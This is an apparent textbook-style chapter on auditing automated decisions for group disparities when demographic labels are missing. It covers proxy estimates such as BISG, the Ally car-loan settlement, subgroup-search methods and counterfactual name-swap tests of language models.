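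The margin of error is about 3.4 points, compared with 4.2 from the sample alone, so the proxy data make 2,000 replies about as useful as 3,000 without them. With a better proxy, where B made up 95% of East and 5% of West, the 2,000 replies would be as useful as more than 9,000.

The method depends on the sample being random. Suppose the lender's rejected B applicants are half as likely to reply as everyone else, perhaps because they trust the lender less. The sample then contains too few of them, so the corrected gap comes out too low, at 10.9 points, with a margin of error that still looks small. Adding more replies of the same kind would narrow the interval around 10.9 without removing the bias.

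The group shares may reveal uneven response rates. In this example, members of B make up 80% of applicants in East but only 75% of replies, so they reply less often. The shares don't show whether B's rejected members are the ones missing. An auditor can follow up a random subset of the people who did not reply, or use records created for another purpose, as the Treasury did with voter files in the tax study.

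### What a cryptographic proof cannot show

A company can use a zero-knowledge proof to convince outsiders that it passed an audit without showing them its model or data. The company first publishes a digital fingerprint of the model and the data, which reveals neither but would change if either did. It then produces a proof that the gap between groups, when this model is applied to these data, is below some limit. Anyone can check the proof, and a company whose gap is too large cannot feasibly forge one.

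But the proof covers only the data the company supplied. Suppose the lender deletes 125 of the 250 rejected B applicants from its file. B's approval rate rises from 250/500, or 50%, to 250/375, or 67%, and the gap shrinks from 20 points to 3.3. A proof that the gap in this file is below 5 points would still be valid. It would also be valid if the group labels were wrong or the lender had invented the applicants.

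Oasis Labs' *Privacy-Preserving AI* lists zero-knowledge range proofs among the techniques in Meta's system. These proofs show that a hidden number lies within an allowed range, so nobody can enter 500 where the answer should be 0 or 1. They cannot detect a false answer within that range, such as a 1 from someone who should have entered 0.

The remedy is to get the data from someone other than the auditee. In Kilbertus and colleagues' design, users send their ordinary data directly to the regulator and split the record of their group membership between the regulator and the company, so that neither can read it alone. The regulator also keeps a fingerprint of the approved model. Someone who is denied a mortgage can ask the regulator to check whether the approved model would have made the same decision, which could expose a company that passed the audit with one model and deployed another.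 But this catches the switch only if someone whose decision changed complains. The design can also hide users' ordinary data from the regulator, but then the regulator can't check that the data are correct.

### Objections to being counted

Some people object to group data for reasons that better privacy technology does not resolve. During the Second World War, the German occupiers of the Netherlands found Jews through population registers that recorded religion. People whose group has suffered from such records have good reason to doubt that today's safeguards will survive a change of government. Osoba and colleagues describe less extreme risks, including that fairness data will be reused to discriminate. They note that these harms fall hardest on the people the measurement is supposed to protect, and that the harms grow with the amount of data and the time it is kept.

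The categories can also be a problem. The American scheme that LinkedIn uses has no category for people of Middle Eastern descent. The federal government added one in 2024, but agencies have until March 2029 to adopt it. In Europe, the relevant groups vary from country to country and may depend on religion, migration or Roma descent. If people don't recognize the group they are assigned to, a disparity measured for that group is hard to interpret, and acting on it is even harder.

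Not measuring disparities also harms the same people. DUO's scoring rule was applied to over 350,000 students and disadvantaged those of non-European background for more than ten years. Journalists found the pattern through surnames and court cases, but the size of the disparity became clear only after someone measured it.

Some disparities can be prevented without collecting group data. Cursor's *State Commission* reports that a Dutch state commission recommended in 2026 that the government stop profiling people and check either everyone or a random sample. Random selection would remove the disparity in who gets checked, but not any bias in how inspectors judge the people they visit. Lenders and employers cannot choose at random, so they have a stronger reason to measure disparities. The argument for measuring is strongest when the auditee commits in advance to act on the result, because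 otherwise people bear the risk of having their group data collected without any benefit. Affected groups should also have a say in which categories are used, who holds the data, and when the data are deleted. Airbnb developed Project Lighthouse with civil rights and privacy organizations, which is a reasonable start, but consulting an organization does not establish that the people it represents consent.

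## Searching for harmed subgroups without any group labels

For disability, sexual orientation and often religion, an auditor may have no group labels and no usable proxy. The auditor still has a record of how well the system served each person, and can use it to calculate how badly any group of a given size could be doing and to search for describable sets of people with unusually bad outcomes. Neither method measures the disparity between two named groups.

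### A ceiling on any group's error rate

Suppose a benefits agency uses speech recognition on its phone line, and staff have checked the transcripts of 1,000 callers. The table sorts the callers by the share of their words that the software got wrong.

| Callers, worst-served first | Error rate | Running share of callers | Average error rate so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40% | 5% | 40% |
| 50 | 30% | 10% | 35% |
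| 100 | 20% | 20% | 27.5% |
| 300 | 10% | 50% | 17% |
| 500 | 3% | 100% | 10% |

If disabled people make up at least 10% of callers, their average error rate cannot be above 35%, the average for the worst-served tenth:

$$\frac{0.05\times40+0.05\times30}{0.10}=35$$

Replacing any member of a group with a worse-served outsider raises the group's average harm, so the group of 100 with the highest average harm is the 100 worst-served callers. A larger group has to include some better-served people, so its highest possible average is lower.

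The 35% ceiling is loose because disabled callers reach it only if they are exactly the 100 worst-served callers. If half of them were in that worst-served tenth and the other half were typical of the remaining callers, who average 7.2%, their rate would be 21%. They could also all be among the best-served callers, at 3%. The difference between disabled callers and everyone else could therefore range from −8 to 28 points, much like the assumption-free bounds for East and West. The same ceiling applies to left-handed callers, or to any other tenth of callers.

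Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, suggest setting the share to the size of the smallest group the auditor wants to protect. The auditor can also start from the highest acceptable error rate and find the smallest share for which every group at least that large is sure to stay within the limit. For a limit of 20% on this phone line, that share is 35% of callers, so the calculation gives no assurance about smaller groups, which include most minorities.

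*Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) gives an earlier bound that is looser still. For a 10% group here, the bound is 40%, because its formula also allows groups as small as about 1% of callers. The paper also raises the problem that badly served users leave. In one simulation, two groups started with equal numbers and similar accuracy, but after 500 rounds of retraining one had almost disappeared. An audit of current users would barely register that group, so the auditor should look at people who quit as well.

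Yes-or-no decisions need an extra step. If a lender wrongly rejects 100 of 1,000 good applicants, the worst-served tenth are those 100, so the ceiling is 100%, which is useless. Li and colleagues first predict each person's chance of an error from chosen attributes, then average the highest predictions. Suppose the lender wrongly rejected 60 of the 200 applicants with a gap in their work history (30%) and 40 of the other 800 (5%). The ceiling for a tenth of applicants drops to 30%, but it now covers only groups whose members are wrongly rejected as often as other people with the same attributes. The weighting estimator relies on the same assumption. If those 60 people all belonged to a group of 100 disabled applicants, that group's rate would be at least 60%, well above the ceiling.

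The ceiling is more useful for comparing systems. Li and colleagues compared four models that classify satellite images, all about 60% accurate. The model with the best worst-case result on older images classified 38% of new African images correctly, compared with 31 to 33% for the others. In data on 4,788 warfarin patients, four dosing models did about equally well overall, but the error for the worst-served 5% of patients was up to six times the average.

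### Errors that a simple model can locate

The errors affecting the worst-served callers may be due to chance rather than to anything the callers have in common. *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning* (Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues, 2020) proposed concentrating on errors that a simple model can locate from the recorded features. ARL, the method it introduced, is a training method, but an auditor can use the same idea.

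ARL trains two models in turns. The learner predicts the outcome, for example whether someone has a high income. The adversary sees each person's features and the correct answer, and learns to give high scores where the learner makes large errors. Person $i$'s weight in the next round of training depends on their score $f_i$ and the average score $\bar f$:

$$\lambda_i=1+\frac{f_i}{\bar f}$$

Suppose the adversary gives a score of 0.9 to 100 people in a high-error region and 0.1 to the other 900. The average score is 0.18, so the weights are 6 and about 1.6, and the learner puts more emphasis on reducing errors for the 100. A simple adversary can pick out a group such as older people with short job histories, but not 100 people scattered at random.

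The original results were mixed. Lahoti and colleagues measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random person with the outcome above a random person without it. ARL raised the worst-off group's AUC from 0.867 to 0.881 on census income data and from 0.790 to 0.798 on law school data. On COMPAS, a dataset for predicting reoffending, it fell from 0.674 to 0.658. They attributed the drop to race being harder to infer from the other data in COMPAS: a linear model did so with 61% accuracy, compared with 90% and 94% in the first two datasets. But most people in those two datasets are White, so guessing "White" every time would also score well, which weakens the comparison. The NeurIPS review summary for *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning* (2020) included a request for a clearer explanation of the COMPAS failure.

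ARL showed less benefit in later tests. *When Fair Classification Meets Noisy Protected Attributes* (Ghosh, Kvitca and Wilson, 2023) compared 14 methods and recommended ARL among four that did consistently well. However, ARL's fairness varied between runs on one of the four datasets, and it left a gap between men and women on another. *Towards Harmless Rawlsian Fairness Regardless of Demographic Prior* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reran ARL on the census income data. On a different accuracy measure, the worst group scored 71.9 with ARL and 72.2 with ordinary training. Other methods probably have similar problems. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021) found that no method it tested on patient data consistently beat ordinary training, and *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) found that well-tuned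 ordinary training often matched specialized methods on images.

Ghosh and colleagues also point out that checking whether ARL works in a given setting requires demographic data. If a vendor says its model is fair because it was trained with ARL, an auditor should ask for a test on people whose groups are known.

### Clustering the Dutch student-grant scores

Auditors can use clustering to search directly for harmed sets of people. Holstege and colleagues tried it on the risk scores of DUO, the Dutch student-grant agency, and used the statistics office's data on origin only afterwards, to see what the search had found. Their algorithm starts with everyone in one cluster, then repeatedly splits the cluster in which the outcome varies most into two sets of people with similar features. It stops when further splits would make the clusters too small.

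They ran it on 214,599 students from 2014, using the three main inputs to DUO's rule: type of education, age and distance from parents.

| Cluster | Students | Scored high risk | Estimated share of non-European background |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, all at university | 56,354 | 3% | 10% |
| 2, mostly in higher professional education | 123,203 | 19% | 17% |
| 3, more often vocational and close to parents | 35,042 | 50% | 41% |

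The worst cluster had the highest share of students of non-European background, so the search would have given investigators a useful lead. But most of what the first three columns show was already in DUO's rulebook. Under the rule, a score of 60 or more counted as high risk. A student aged 15 to 18 on the lowest vocational track, living within a kilometer of their parents, scored 120 points, while a university student of the same age living 20 to 50 kilometers away scored 28. The evidence about migrants came from the last column, which the statistics office supplied.

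A confirmed search can establish that some describable set of people is served badly, but not that a protected group is. By the estimates in the table, only 41% of the students in cluster 3 had a non-European background, and the cluster contained only about 35% of all students with that background. Holstege and colleagues likewise say that their tool alone cannot establish prohibited discrimination.

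Finding no difference is even weaker evidence. Suppose disabled applicants make up 5% of every cluster, and a system wrongly rejects 30% of them and 10% of everyone else. Every cluster then has an error rate of 11%, so the search finds no difference between clusters. The choice of outcome also matters. The DUO search covered only risk scores, but most of the disparity arose later, when staff picked students for checks.

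A suspicious cluster is best used to decide where to collect group data. An auditor with a budget for 600 survey replies could seek 300 from people inside the cluster and 300 from people outside it, then compare outcomes by self-reported group within each set.

### Coherent sets of errors

Photographs, recordings and free text have no short list of features to cluster on. Tools for these data turn each item into a list of numbers, with similar items getting similar numbers, and then look for groups of similar items with many errors. The same approach can group chatbot conversations. Researchers call a group with many errors an error slice. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) defines an error slice as a set whose average error exceeds the overall average by a chosen margin and whose members are as alike as possible. *Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings* (2023)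 instead treats similarity as a shared cause, grouping items whose predictions depend on the training data in similar ways.

A person then has to name the slice, and this step often goes wrong. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) warns that a model that does badly on a discovered slice often does not do badly on the whole concept the slice seems to represent. Suppose a tool finds 40 messages about wheelchairs, 20 of which the system misunderstood, and the auditor labels the slice "fails on wheelchair users". The full records turn out to contain 400 messages about wheelchairs, with 40 errors, so the error rate is 10%, the same as the system's usual rate. The tool had selected a subset with unusually many errors. The auditor should therefore write the description first, then collect every message that fits it and calculate the error rate on those. Even then, the result may not hold for wheelchair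 users, because other people also mention wheelchairs.

The tools also need testing. *Domino* (2022) tests them on models with known weak spots and counts how often a tool finds those spots. An auditor could do something similar by corrupting the results for one known set, such as callers over 70, and checking that the tool reports that set.

### Allowing for the size of the search

A search through many subgroups will find one that looks bad even if the system treats everyone alike. Suppose an auditor examines 100 separate subgroups of 100 people each, and the true error rate is 10% in all of them. By chance alone, the worst subgroup will typically have an observed error rate of about 18%. Testing each subgroup against the 10% average at the usual 5% level would flag about five of them.

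The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. Here the level becomes 0.05/100, or 0.0005, and a subgroup needs an error rate above about 20%, instead of 16%, to be flagged. The auditor would then miss a subgroup with a true error rate of 20% about half the time. The number of tests also has to include every subgroup the search considered. Ten yes-or-no features produce 1,160 subgroups when each is defined by one, two or three features.

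Held-out data usually works better. The auditor searches one part of the records, writes down the worst subgroup, and tests it on the other part. Because only one subgroup is tested, the auditor can use the ordinary 5% significance level. The records should be split by person, because a caller who appears in both parts could make the same chance disparity show up in each. The auditor also cannot adjust the subgroup after the test and test it again on the same people.

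Holstege and colleagues used both remedies. When they simulated data with no real differences, clusters still differed on the data used to find them, but not on new data. For DUO, they set aside 20% of the students. Among those students, 49.5% of cluster 3 scored as high risk, compared with 14.0% of everyone else, so the finding was not a product of the search. A new search of the 2019 records found two clusters, with high-risk rates of 46% and 17%.

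### When the errors point at the wrong people

Checking results on held-out data guards against chance findings, but not against wrong labels in the records. Suppose 100 workers from one group are all equally good, but managers unfairly rated 30 of them as poor. A hiring tool that recommends all 100 appears to make 30 errors, while one that copies the managers' prejudice and rejects those 30 appears to make none. The search would flag the fair tool and clear the biased one, even on held-out records, because those contain the same bias.

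Experiments on training show that random mistakes in the answers also misdirect methods that focus on large errors. In a small example in *Focus on the Common Good* (2021), two groups had 450 members each and a third had 100. With 20% of the answers flipped in one of the large groups, a method that concentrates on the worst-scoring group trained only on the group with flipped answers and neglected the minority. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) reports a test of the same method on sorting bird photographs into two types. With 30% of the answers wrong, its accuracy on the worst group fell to barely better than guessing, from 90.6% to 52.2%.

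Limiting the search to groups that a simple rule can describe helps against scattered mistakes. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) found that this kept training focused on the real minority, because no simple rule picks out people whose answers are wrong at random. The limit doesn't help when the mistakes are concentrated in one group, as with the managers' ratings, because a simple rule may describe that group well. Before accepting that a subgroup is harmed, the auditor should have someone recheck a random sample of its supposed errors and some of its supposed successes, without seeing what the system decided.

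Some people's outcomes are also harder to predict. If half of all first-time borrowers repay and nothing in their files shows which half, any lender will be wrong about half of them, however fairly it treats them. If 95% of borrowers with long records repay, approving all of them is wrong only 5% of the time. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025) warn in *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* that the "least advantaged group" in such methods may consist mainly of misclassified cases rather than a disadvantaged community. An auditor can check by training a model on the subgroup alone. If that model does much better on held-out members than the auditee's system, the system's predictions for the subgroup could be improved. If it does no better, the auditee may need better information about them, such as rent payments for borrowers with no credit history.

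## What regulators and lenders did with proxy estimates

US regulators that lack group labels have usually estimated them with BISG. The largest test was in car lending, where the CFPB and the Justice Department used BISG between 2013 and 2016 in cases against Ally, Fifth Third Bank and the finance arms of Honda and Toyota. The agencies then had to decide which borrowers to compensate without knowing anyone's race.

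### The Ally settlement

When someone finances a car through a dealer, the dealer sends the application to a lender, which replies with a "buy rate", the lowest interest rate it will accept given the borrower's credit risk. Ally let dealers charge more than this rate and paid them for the difference. The mark-up could reach 2.5 percentage points on loans of up to five years and 2 points on longer ones.

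According to the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2013), the agencies analyzed more than 800,000 contracts that Ally bought in the year to March 2012. They used the BISG probabilities directly in their models, as in the regression estimator.

| Group | Average mark-up above White borrowers' | Borrowers who paid more than the White average, April 2011 to December 2013 | Average extra interest for those borrowers |
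|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 29 basis points | 100,000 | Over $300 |
| Hispanic | 20 basis points | 125,000 | Over $200 |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 22 basis points | 10,000 | Over $200 |

On a five-year, $25,000 loan at about 5%, an extra 29 basis points costs roughly $3.30 a month, or $200 in total.

Ally put $80 million into a fund for borrowers and paid an $18 million penalty, without admitting or denying the findings. Ally said in a statement carried by the trade magazine F&I and Showroom that it based its prices solely on creditworthiness and contract characteristics. That describes the buy rate, but the agencies had objected to the dealers' mark-ups. Quartz's *The US is using a race-predicting algorithm to identify victims* reported that the government did not believe the discrimination was deliberate.

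The order let Ally keep its mark-up limits if it checked for disparities every quarter and compensated borrowers when the annual gap reached an agreed level. Ally paid about $38.9 million in additional compensation for loans made in 2014. In the later settlements, Honda agreed to pay borrowers $24 million, Fifth Third $18 million and Toyota up to $21.9 million. These lenders also agreed to limit mark-ups to 125 basis points on loans of up to five years and 100 on longer ones. Lower limits reduce how large disparities can be, and they don't require estimates of borrowers' race.

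### How much error came from BISG

The main statistical challenge came from Baines and Courchane (2014), two economists working for the American Financial Services Association (AFSA), a trade group for consumer lenders. In *Fair Lending*, they tested BISG on mortgages, where they knew borrowers' reported race. Among about 190,000 loans, Black borrowers' annual percentage rate was 14.1 basis points higher than White borrowers' when they used reported race, but 26.4 basis points higher when they used BISG. BISG also gave an estimate of 19,072 Black borrowers, though only 12,022 had reported being Black.

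The two errors multiply when a regulator calculates total harm as the number of borrowers times the average gap:

$$\frac{19{,}072\times26.4}{12{,}022\times14.1}\approx3.0$$

BISG would therefore have tripled the estimated harm to Black borrowers. It overstated the gap for Hispanic borrowers by 56% but their number by only 3%.

These figures may not apply to car loans. BISG overcounts Black mortgage borrowers partly because Black households are less likely to buy homes. Survey data in the same study show that Black households made up 13.0% of all households in 2012, 6.0% of those financing a new car and 14.4% of those financing a used one. Overcounting was therefore likely for new-car loans, but there was little reason to expect it for used-car loans. The error in the Ally estimates is unknown because nobody had data on the borrowers' actual race.

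The CFPB defended BISG as the best available method. In the bureau's own test on mortgage applicants, BISG gave a randomly chosen Black applicant a higher probability of being Black than a randomly chosen applicant from another group 95% of the time, compared with 87% for surname alone and 90% for neighborhood alone. The bureau rejected the probability cut-offs that some lenders used, which usually undercount minority borrowers and can shrink the measured gap. It published its code, said it would update the method, and described proxy statistics as only one factor in a fair lending review.

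The bureau was right that BISG outperformed the other proxies, but a proxy that ranks people well can still give a biased estimate of the gap between groups. The bureau's accuracy test compared estimated race with reported race but did not check whether the exclusion condition held for mark-ups.

### Which borrowers to compare

Even with perfect race data, regulators and lenders would have disagreed about whether to compare customers across dealers or within each dealer. Baines and Courchane describe an urban dealer that charges every customer a mark-up of 200 basis points and a suburban dealer that charges every customer 150. Suppose each has 100 customers, and 60 of the urban dealer's customers and 20 of the suburban dealer's are Black. Across both dealers, Black customers pay an average of 187.5 basis points and White customers 166.7. The gap is 20.8 basis points, although each dealer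 charges its own Black and White customers the same mark-up.

That gap comes from the choice to pool dealers, and a proxy can enlarge it. If the auditor knows only that customers have a 60% chance of being Black at one dealer and 20% at the other, regression divides the 50-basis-point difference between the dealers by 0.4 and gives a gap of 125 basis points. The weighting estimator gives the correct 20.8. In practice, adding surnames would reduce the regression error.

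The CFPB held Ally responsible for the gap across all its dealers because Ally had let them set mark-ups and paid them for doing so. On that view, comparing customers only within each dealer would leave out part of the harm caused by Ally's policy. Lenders replied that a dealer's rent or local competition could explain its prices. Both comparisons are useful because the one within dealers tests whether a dealer treats its customers differently by group, and the pooled one shows the total effect of the lender's policy.

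Baines and Courchane also tested how various controls changed the estimated gaps in 8.2 million car contracts from 2012 and 2013. These results exclude loans with rates subsidized by manufacturers, because dealers generally could not mark those up. All gaps are in basis points relative to White borrowers, with group membership estimated by BISG.

| Comparison | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|
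| No controls | 16.9 | 9.4 | 13.4 |
| Same state | 20.9 | 12.6 | 15.2 |
| Same broad credit-score band | 5.4 | 1.8 | 14.0 |
| Same credit band and metropolitan area | 7.8 | 5.6 | 10.1 |
| No controls, but excluding loans without a mark-up | 7.9 | 6.3 | 11.6 |

Controlling for credit scores removes most of the Black-White gap. The economists gave two justifications for this control. BISG makes more mistakes about Black and Hispanic people with high credit scores, and borrowers with better credit are more likely to have a competing loan offer, which the Justice Department had accepted as a legitimate reason for a lower mark-up. But the buy rate already covers credit risk. If dealers charge people with weak credit more because they have fewer alternatives, the control removes a real effect of the mark-up policy. The smaller gap could reflect a corrected proxy error, a legitimate explanation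 or a hidden disparity, and these data are not enough to distinguish between them.

Excluding loans without a mark-up is harder to defend. Suppose dealers waive the mark-up for 40% of White borrowers and 20% of Black borrowers, and charge everyone else 150 basis points. The average mark-up is then 90 basis points for White borrowers and 120 for Black borrowers, a gap of 30 basis points. Excluding the loans with no mark-up reduces the gap to zero, even though the unequal waivers caused all of it. Baines and Courchane argued that a waiver might reflect a legitimate factor, such as a competing offer. An auditor would need evidence of those offers before excluding the loans.

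The CFPB considered the extra controls that Ally proposed but found too little evidence that they reflected legitimate business needs. A lender that expects to rely on competing offers or inventory pressure should therefore have dealers record these factors when setting the rate.

A later study by Jonathan Lanning, an economist at the Chicago Fed, gave the bureau some support. Using CFPB data and mainly name-and-address proxies, Lanning found higher mark-ups for Black borrowers and, after testing several models of discrimination, identified racial animus among dealers as the likely source. AFSA's *Disparities in Indirect Auto Loans* (2023) replied that the study had neglected problems that Baines and Courchane had raised, including flaws in BISG. Lanning's tests do more to explain the cause than a simple comparison of mark-ups would, but they still depend on estimated race.

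### Paying borrowers whose race was only estimated

An estimate accurate enough to measure an average gap can still be too inaccurate to show whom to pay. With a 50% cut-off, 44% of the mortgage applicants whom Baines and Courchane's version of BISG labeled Black had not reported being Black. The figure in the CFPB's mortgage test was 27%. Some of these applicants belonged to other groups also eligible for Ally payments, but many were White.

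*Unsafe at Any Bureaucracy, Part II* (2016), a report by Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee, describes internal CFPB presentations on how to compensate borrowers. One option was to pay people in proportion to their probability of belonging to an eligible group, so someone with a 40% probability and $200 in excess interest would get $80. This would underpay every actual victim whose probability was below 100% and would also pay many White borrowers.

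The other option was to pay the full amount to everyone above a cut-off. To reach as many people as the bureau had estimated were harmed, staff thought the cut-off would have to be as low as 30 or 40%. They initially recommended three levels:

- Borrowers with a probability above 80% would receive a check unless they opted out.
- Those between 40 and 80% would have to confirm their eligibility first.
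- Anyone else could come forward.

Staff expected that requiring everyone to opt in would protect against payments to White borrowers, but that many victims would not reply. Under the procedure the bureau finally used, people with high proxy probabilities could opt out, and others had to opt in. Only 0.46% opted out, but this is weak evidence that the estimates were accurate, because people had a financial reason not to correct a mistake.

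According to the CFPB's *Harmed Ally borrowers have been sent $80 million in damages*, the payments went to about 301,000 borrowers and co-borrowers on 235,000 loans. In 2013, the bureau had announced that an estimated 235,000 borrowers were harmed. The committee's staff accused it of weakening checks to reach that number. Even if that accusation is wrong, the match between the two figures does not validate BISG, because the bureau chose who was eligible and the size of the fund did not depend on how many people qualified.

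The definition of "overcharged" was a separate problem because it covered any eligible borrower who paid more than the average White mark-up. Suppose half of White borrowers pay 50 basis points and half pay 150, for an average of 100, and Black borrowers pay the same mix. There is no disparity, yet half of the Black borrowers count as overcharged. Better race data would not fix this. To identify individual victims, an auditor has to compare each borrower with similar ones, and even then can usually estimate only how likely it is that someone paid too much.

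### The dispute over the law

Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee called the bureau's method "junk science" in *Unsafe at Any Bureaucracy* (2015). According to the staff, the bureau's director had been warned in internal memos that BISG was less accurate than other available methods and that factors besides discrimination contributed to the gaps. The staff also cited an October 2013 draft memo that described the evidence against Ally as "strictly statistical" at that point. At least in this case, that weakens the bureau's argument that proxy results were only one factor in a review. The full committee did not formally adopt the staff's reports.

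A third report, *Unsafe at Any Bureaucracy, Part III* (2017), by Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee, argued that ECOA does not allow disparate impact claims. If that is right, the Ally case would have failed even with perfect data on race. The lenders settled, so no court decided the legal question or whether the estimates were good enough.

In May 2018, Congress and President Trump repealed the CFPB's 2013 guidance, which had warned lenders that they could be liable for dealers' mark-ups. The repeal prevents the bureau from reissuing substantially the same guidance without a new law. It did not amend ECOA, undo the settlements or prohibit BISG.

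### How lenders search for less discriminatory models

Lenders also use BISG before deploying a credit model. Typically, they score past applicants with the proposed model, estimate their race and calculate the adverse impact ratio. If the ratio is low, analysts look for a less discriminatory alternative, a model that predicts repayment about as well but produces a smaller disparity. They may remove or replace variables, change the model's settings, or add a penalty for disparities during training. They then test the resulting models on applicants who were not in the training data.

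The search can go wrong if it rewards a smaller *estimated* gap. In the earlier example of a lender with applicants in East and West, suppose the lender approves 70% of group A and 50% of group B in both places. A new model approves all 100 group A applicants in East and changes nothing else.

| | Original model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate in East | 54% | 60% |
| Approval rate in West | 66% | 66% |
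| Gap by weighting | 7.2 points | 3.6 points |
| Gap by regression | 20 points | 10 points |
| True gap | 20 points | 26 points |

Both proxy estimates fall by half while the true disparity grows, because the new model helps members of A who live in B's neighborhood. An automated search could choose such a model without anyone intending it, so the lender should check the chosen model on a validation sample, especially if the search changed how the model uses location.

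The most detailed public example is Upstart, an online lender whose AI model considers education and employment. In 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that Upstart would charge a hypothetical graduate of Howard University, a historically Black institution, nearly $3,500 more over a five-year loan than an otherwise identical graduate of New York University. Upstart then agreed with the center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund to have the civil rights law firm Relman Colfax review its model, and the firm published four reports between 2021 and 2024.

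Relman Colfax used BISG to estimate race and found a gap in approvals between Black and White applicants large enough to justify a search for alternative models. The search found models with smaller disparities, but when the review ended in 2024, the firm and Upstart still disagreed about how much predictive accuracy a lender should have to give up. A lender can avoid this disagreement by setting the acceptable loss of accuracy before the search, for example as a maximum increase in expected defaults.

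Upstart's earlier results show how the choice of comparison can make a model look fairer. In 2019 the CFPB published company figures showing that Upstart's model approved 27% more applicants than a traditional model, with increases of 23 to 29% across the groups tested. If a traditional model approves 40% of White and 30% of Black applicants, and both rates rise by 27%, they become 50.8% and 38.1%. More people in each group get loans, but the adverse impact ratio stays at 0.75 and the gap grows from 10 to 12.7 percentage points.

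In 2025, the student lender Earnest reached a settlement with the Massachusetts attorney general, who alleged that it had not tested its models for disparate impact. The state also alleged that Earnest scored applicants partly on the average loan default rate at their college, which put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage. Until 2023, Earnest also automatically rejected applicants who were not citizens or permanent residents. It agreed to pay $2.5 million and to introduce regular testing and formal oversight of its models.

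The college default rate shows why a lender should examine individual variables as well as the overall gap. Using this rate penalizes applicants for other students' defaults, so the lender should check whether it still improves predictions once the model includes the applicant's own finances. A reviewer could find the rule on immigration status in Earnest's procedures without estimating anyone's race.

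### Colorado's and New York's insurance rules

Colorado's SB21-169, a 2021 law, forbids insurers to use outside consumer data or algorithms in ways that unfairly discriminate by race and other protected traits. The state's insurance division proposed a detailed test for life insurers in September 2023:

1. Estimate each applicant's race or ethnicity with BIFSG, using four groups: Black, Hispanic, Asian or Pacific Islander, and White.
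2. Run a regression of approvals on estimated group, controlling for factors such as age, sex, tobacco use, policy type and amount of coverage.
3. Do the same for the premium per $1,000 of coverage.
4. If a gap is statistically significant and reaches 5 percentage points in approvals or 5% in premiums, test which outside data contribute to it.

A fixed trigger makes insurers' results easier to compare, but proxy errors can move a measured gap above or below it. In the North Carolina car insurance data that Xin and colleagues studied, mislabeling alone shrank the measured Black-White premium gap by 36%. The same proportional error would turn a true 7% gap into 4.5%, so the insurer would do no further testing. When the link between labeling errors and ZIP-code prices was included, the measured gap was 29% too large. That error would turn a true 4% gap into 5.1% and trigger an unnecessary investigation.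 Life insurers generally don't set prices by ZIP code, so underestimation is probably the greater risk for them.

The controls may not remove the second error. Xin and colleagues found that mislabeling remained associated with unexplained differences in premiums even after they adjusted for each ZIP code's racial makeup, income, poverty and unemployment. They recommend using proxy tests to decide what to investigate, not as a definitive measure of discrimination. Their 2026 paper still describes Colorado's testing rule as a draft. Separate Colorado rules on how insurers govern their models are already in force.

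New York's Insurance Circular Letter No. 7, issued in July 2024, lets insurers choose how to test for group disparities. An insurer that uses AI or outside consumer data in underwriting or pricing should assess whether protected groups fare disproportionately badly. If they do, the insurer should look for a legitimate explanation, and even if it finds one, it should search for a less discriminatory alternative. The letter suggests several measures, including adverse impact ratios, but doesn't prescribe a particular proxy or threshold. Insurers can use the group data they have or infer membership with accepted statistical methods. Because the insurer chooses the estimator, an outside reviewer should ask for the test plan and when the insurer wrote it.

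### What federal supervisors still use

Federal bank supervisors have largely withdrawn from the kind of analysis used against Ally. In an April 2025 memo on its priorities, the CFPB ruled out bias cases based solely on statistics and favored cases of intentional discrimination with identifiable victims. The regulator of national banks stopped examining for disparate impact in July 2025, and the FDIC removed it from its examination manual in August. In 2026, the CFPB amended Regulation B, its main credit rule, to remove disparate impact.

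State attorneys general and insurance regulators are now more likely than federal examiners to demand these tests, as the Earnest settlement and New York's letter show. Private plaintiffs can also use proxy statistics where a law still covers unequal effects.

A federal case over dealer mark-ups remains possible if investigators can show disparate treatment. Dealers meet their customers, and if Lanning is right about racial animus, some charge Black customers more because of their race. A BISG gap alone would not satisfy the bureau's 2025 priorities, so investigators would need other evidence, such as dealers' messages or tests in which matched Black and White buyers visit the same dealer.

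## Testing language models by changing the user's apparent identity

In a counterfactual test, the auditor gives a language model the same request several times, changes only an identity cue such as a name, and compares the responses. Because the auditor assigns the cue, nobody has to know or estimate any real person's group. Investigators who send matched Black and White buyers to the same car dealer likewise don't need to estimate anyone's race, because they chose the buyers.

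The method comes from résumé experiments. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with about 5,000 invented résumés. They randomly assigned each résumé a name common among White or Black Americans. Employers called back 9.7% of the applicants with White-sounding names and 6.5% of those with Black-sounding names. Random assignment meant that differences in qualifications could not explain the gap.

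An auditor can submit each job application to a language model under two names, because the model normally has no information from earlier runs unless the auditor supplies it. An employer would notice receiving the same résumé under two names.

### A paired test in numbers

Suppose an auditor runs 1,000 loan applications through a model twice, once with a name typical of group A and once with a name typical of group B. The model recommends approving 650 applications under both names, 50 only under the A name, 30 only under the B name, and 270 under neither. The approval rates are 70% and 68%, and the gap comes entirely from the 80 applications whose result changed:

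$$\frac{50-30}{1{,}000}=2\text{ points},\qquad \text{margin of error}=\frac{1.96\sqrt{50+30-20^2/1{,}000}}{1{,}000}\approx1.7\text{ points}$$

With 1,000 different applications in each group, the margin of error would be about 4 points, too wide to detect this gap. Using the same applications in both groups removes the differences between applicants.

Only the imbalance between 50 and 30 is evidence that the name matters. The total of 80 changes does not by itself measure bias, because language models often give different answers to an identical request. If the auditor ran every application twice under the same name, perhaps 35 approvals would become denials and 35 denials would become approvals.

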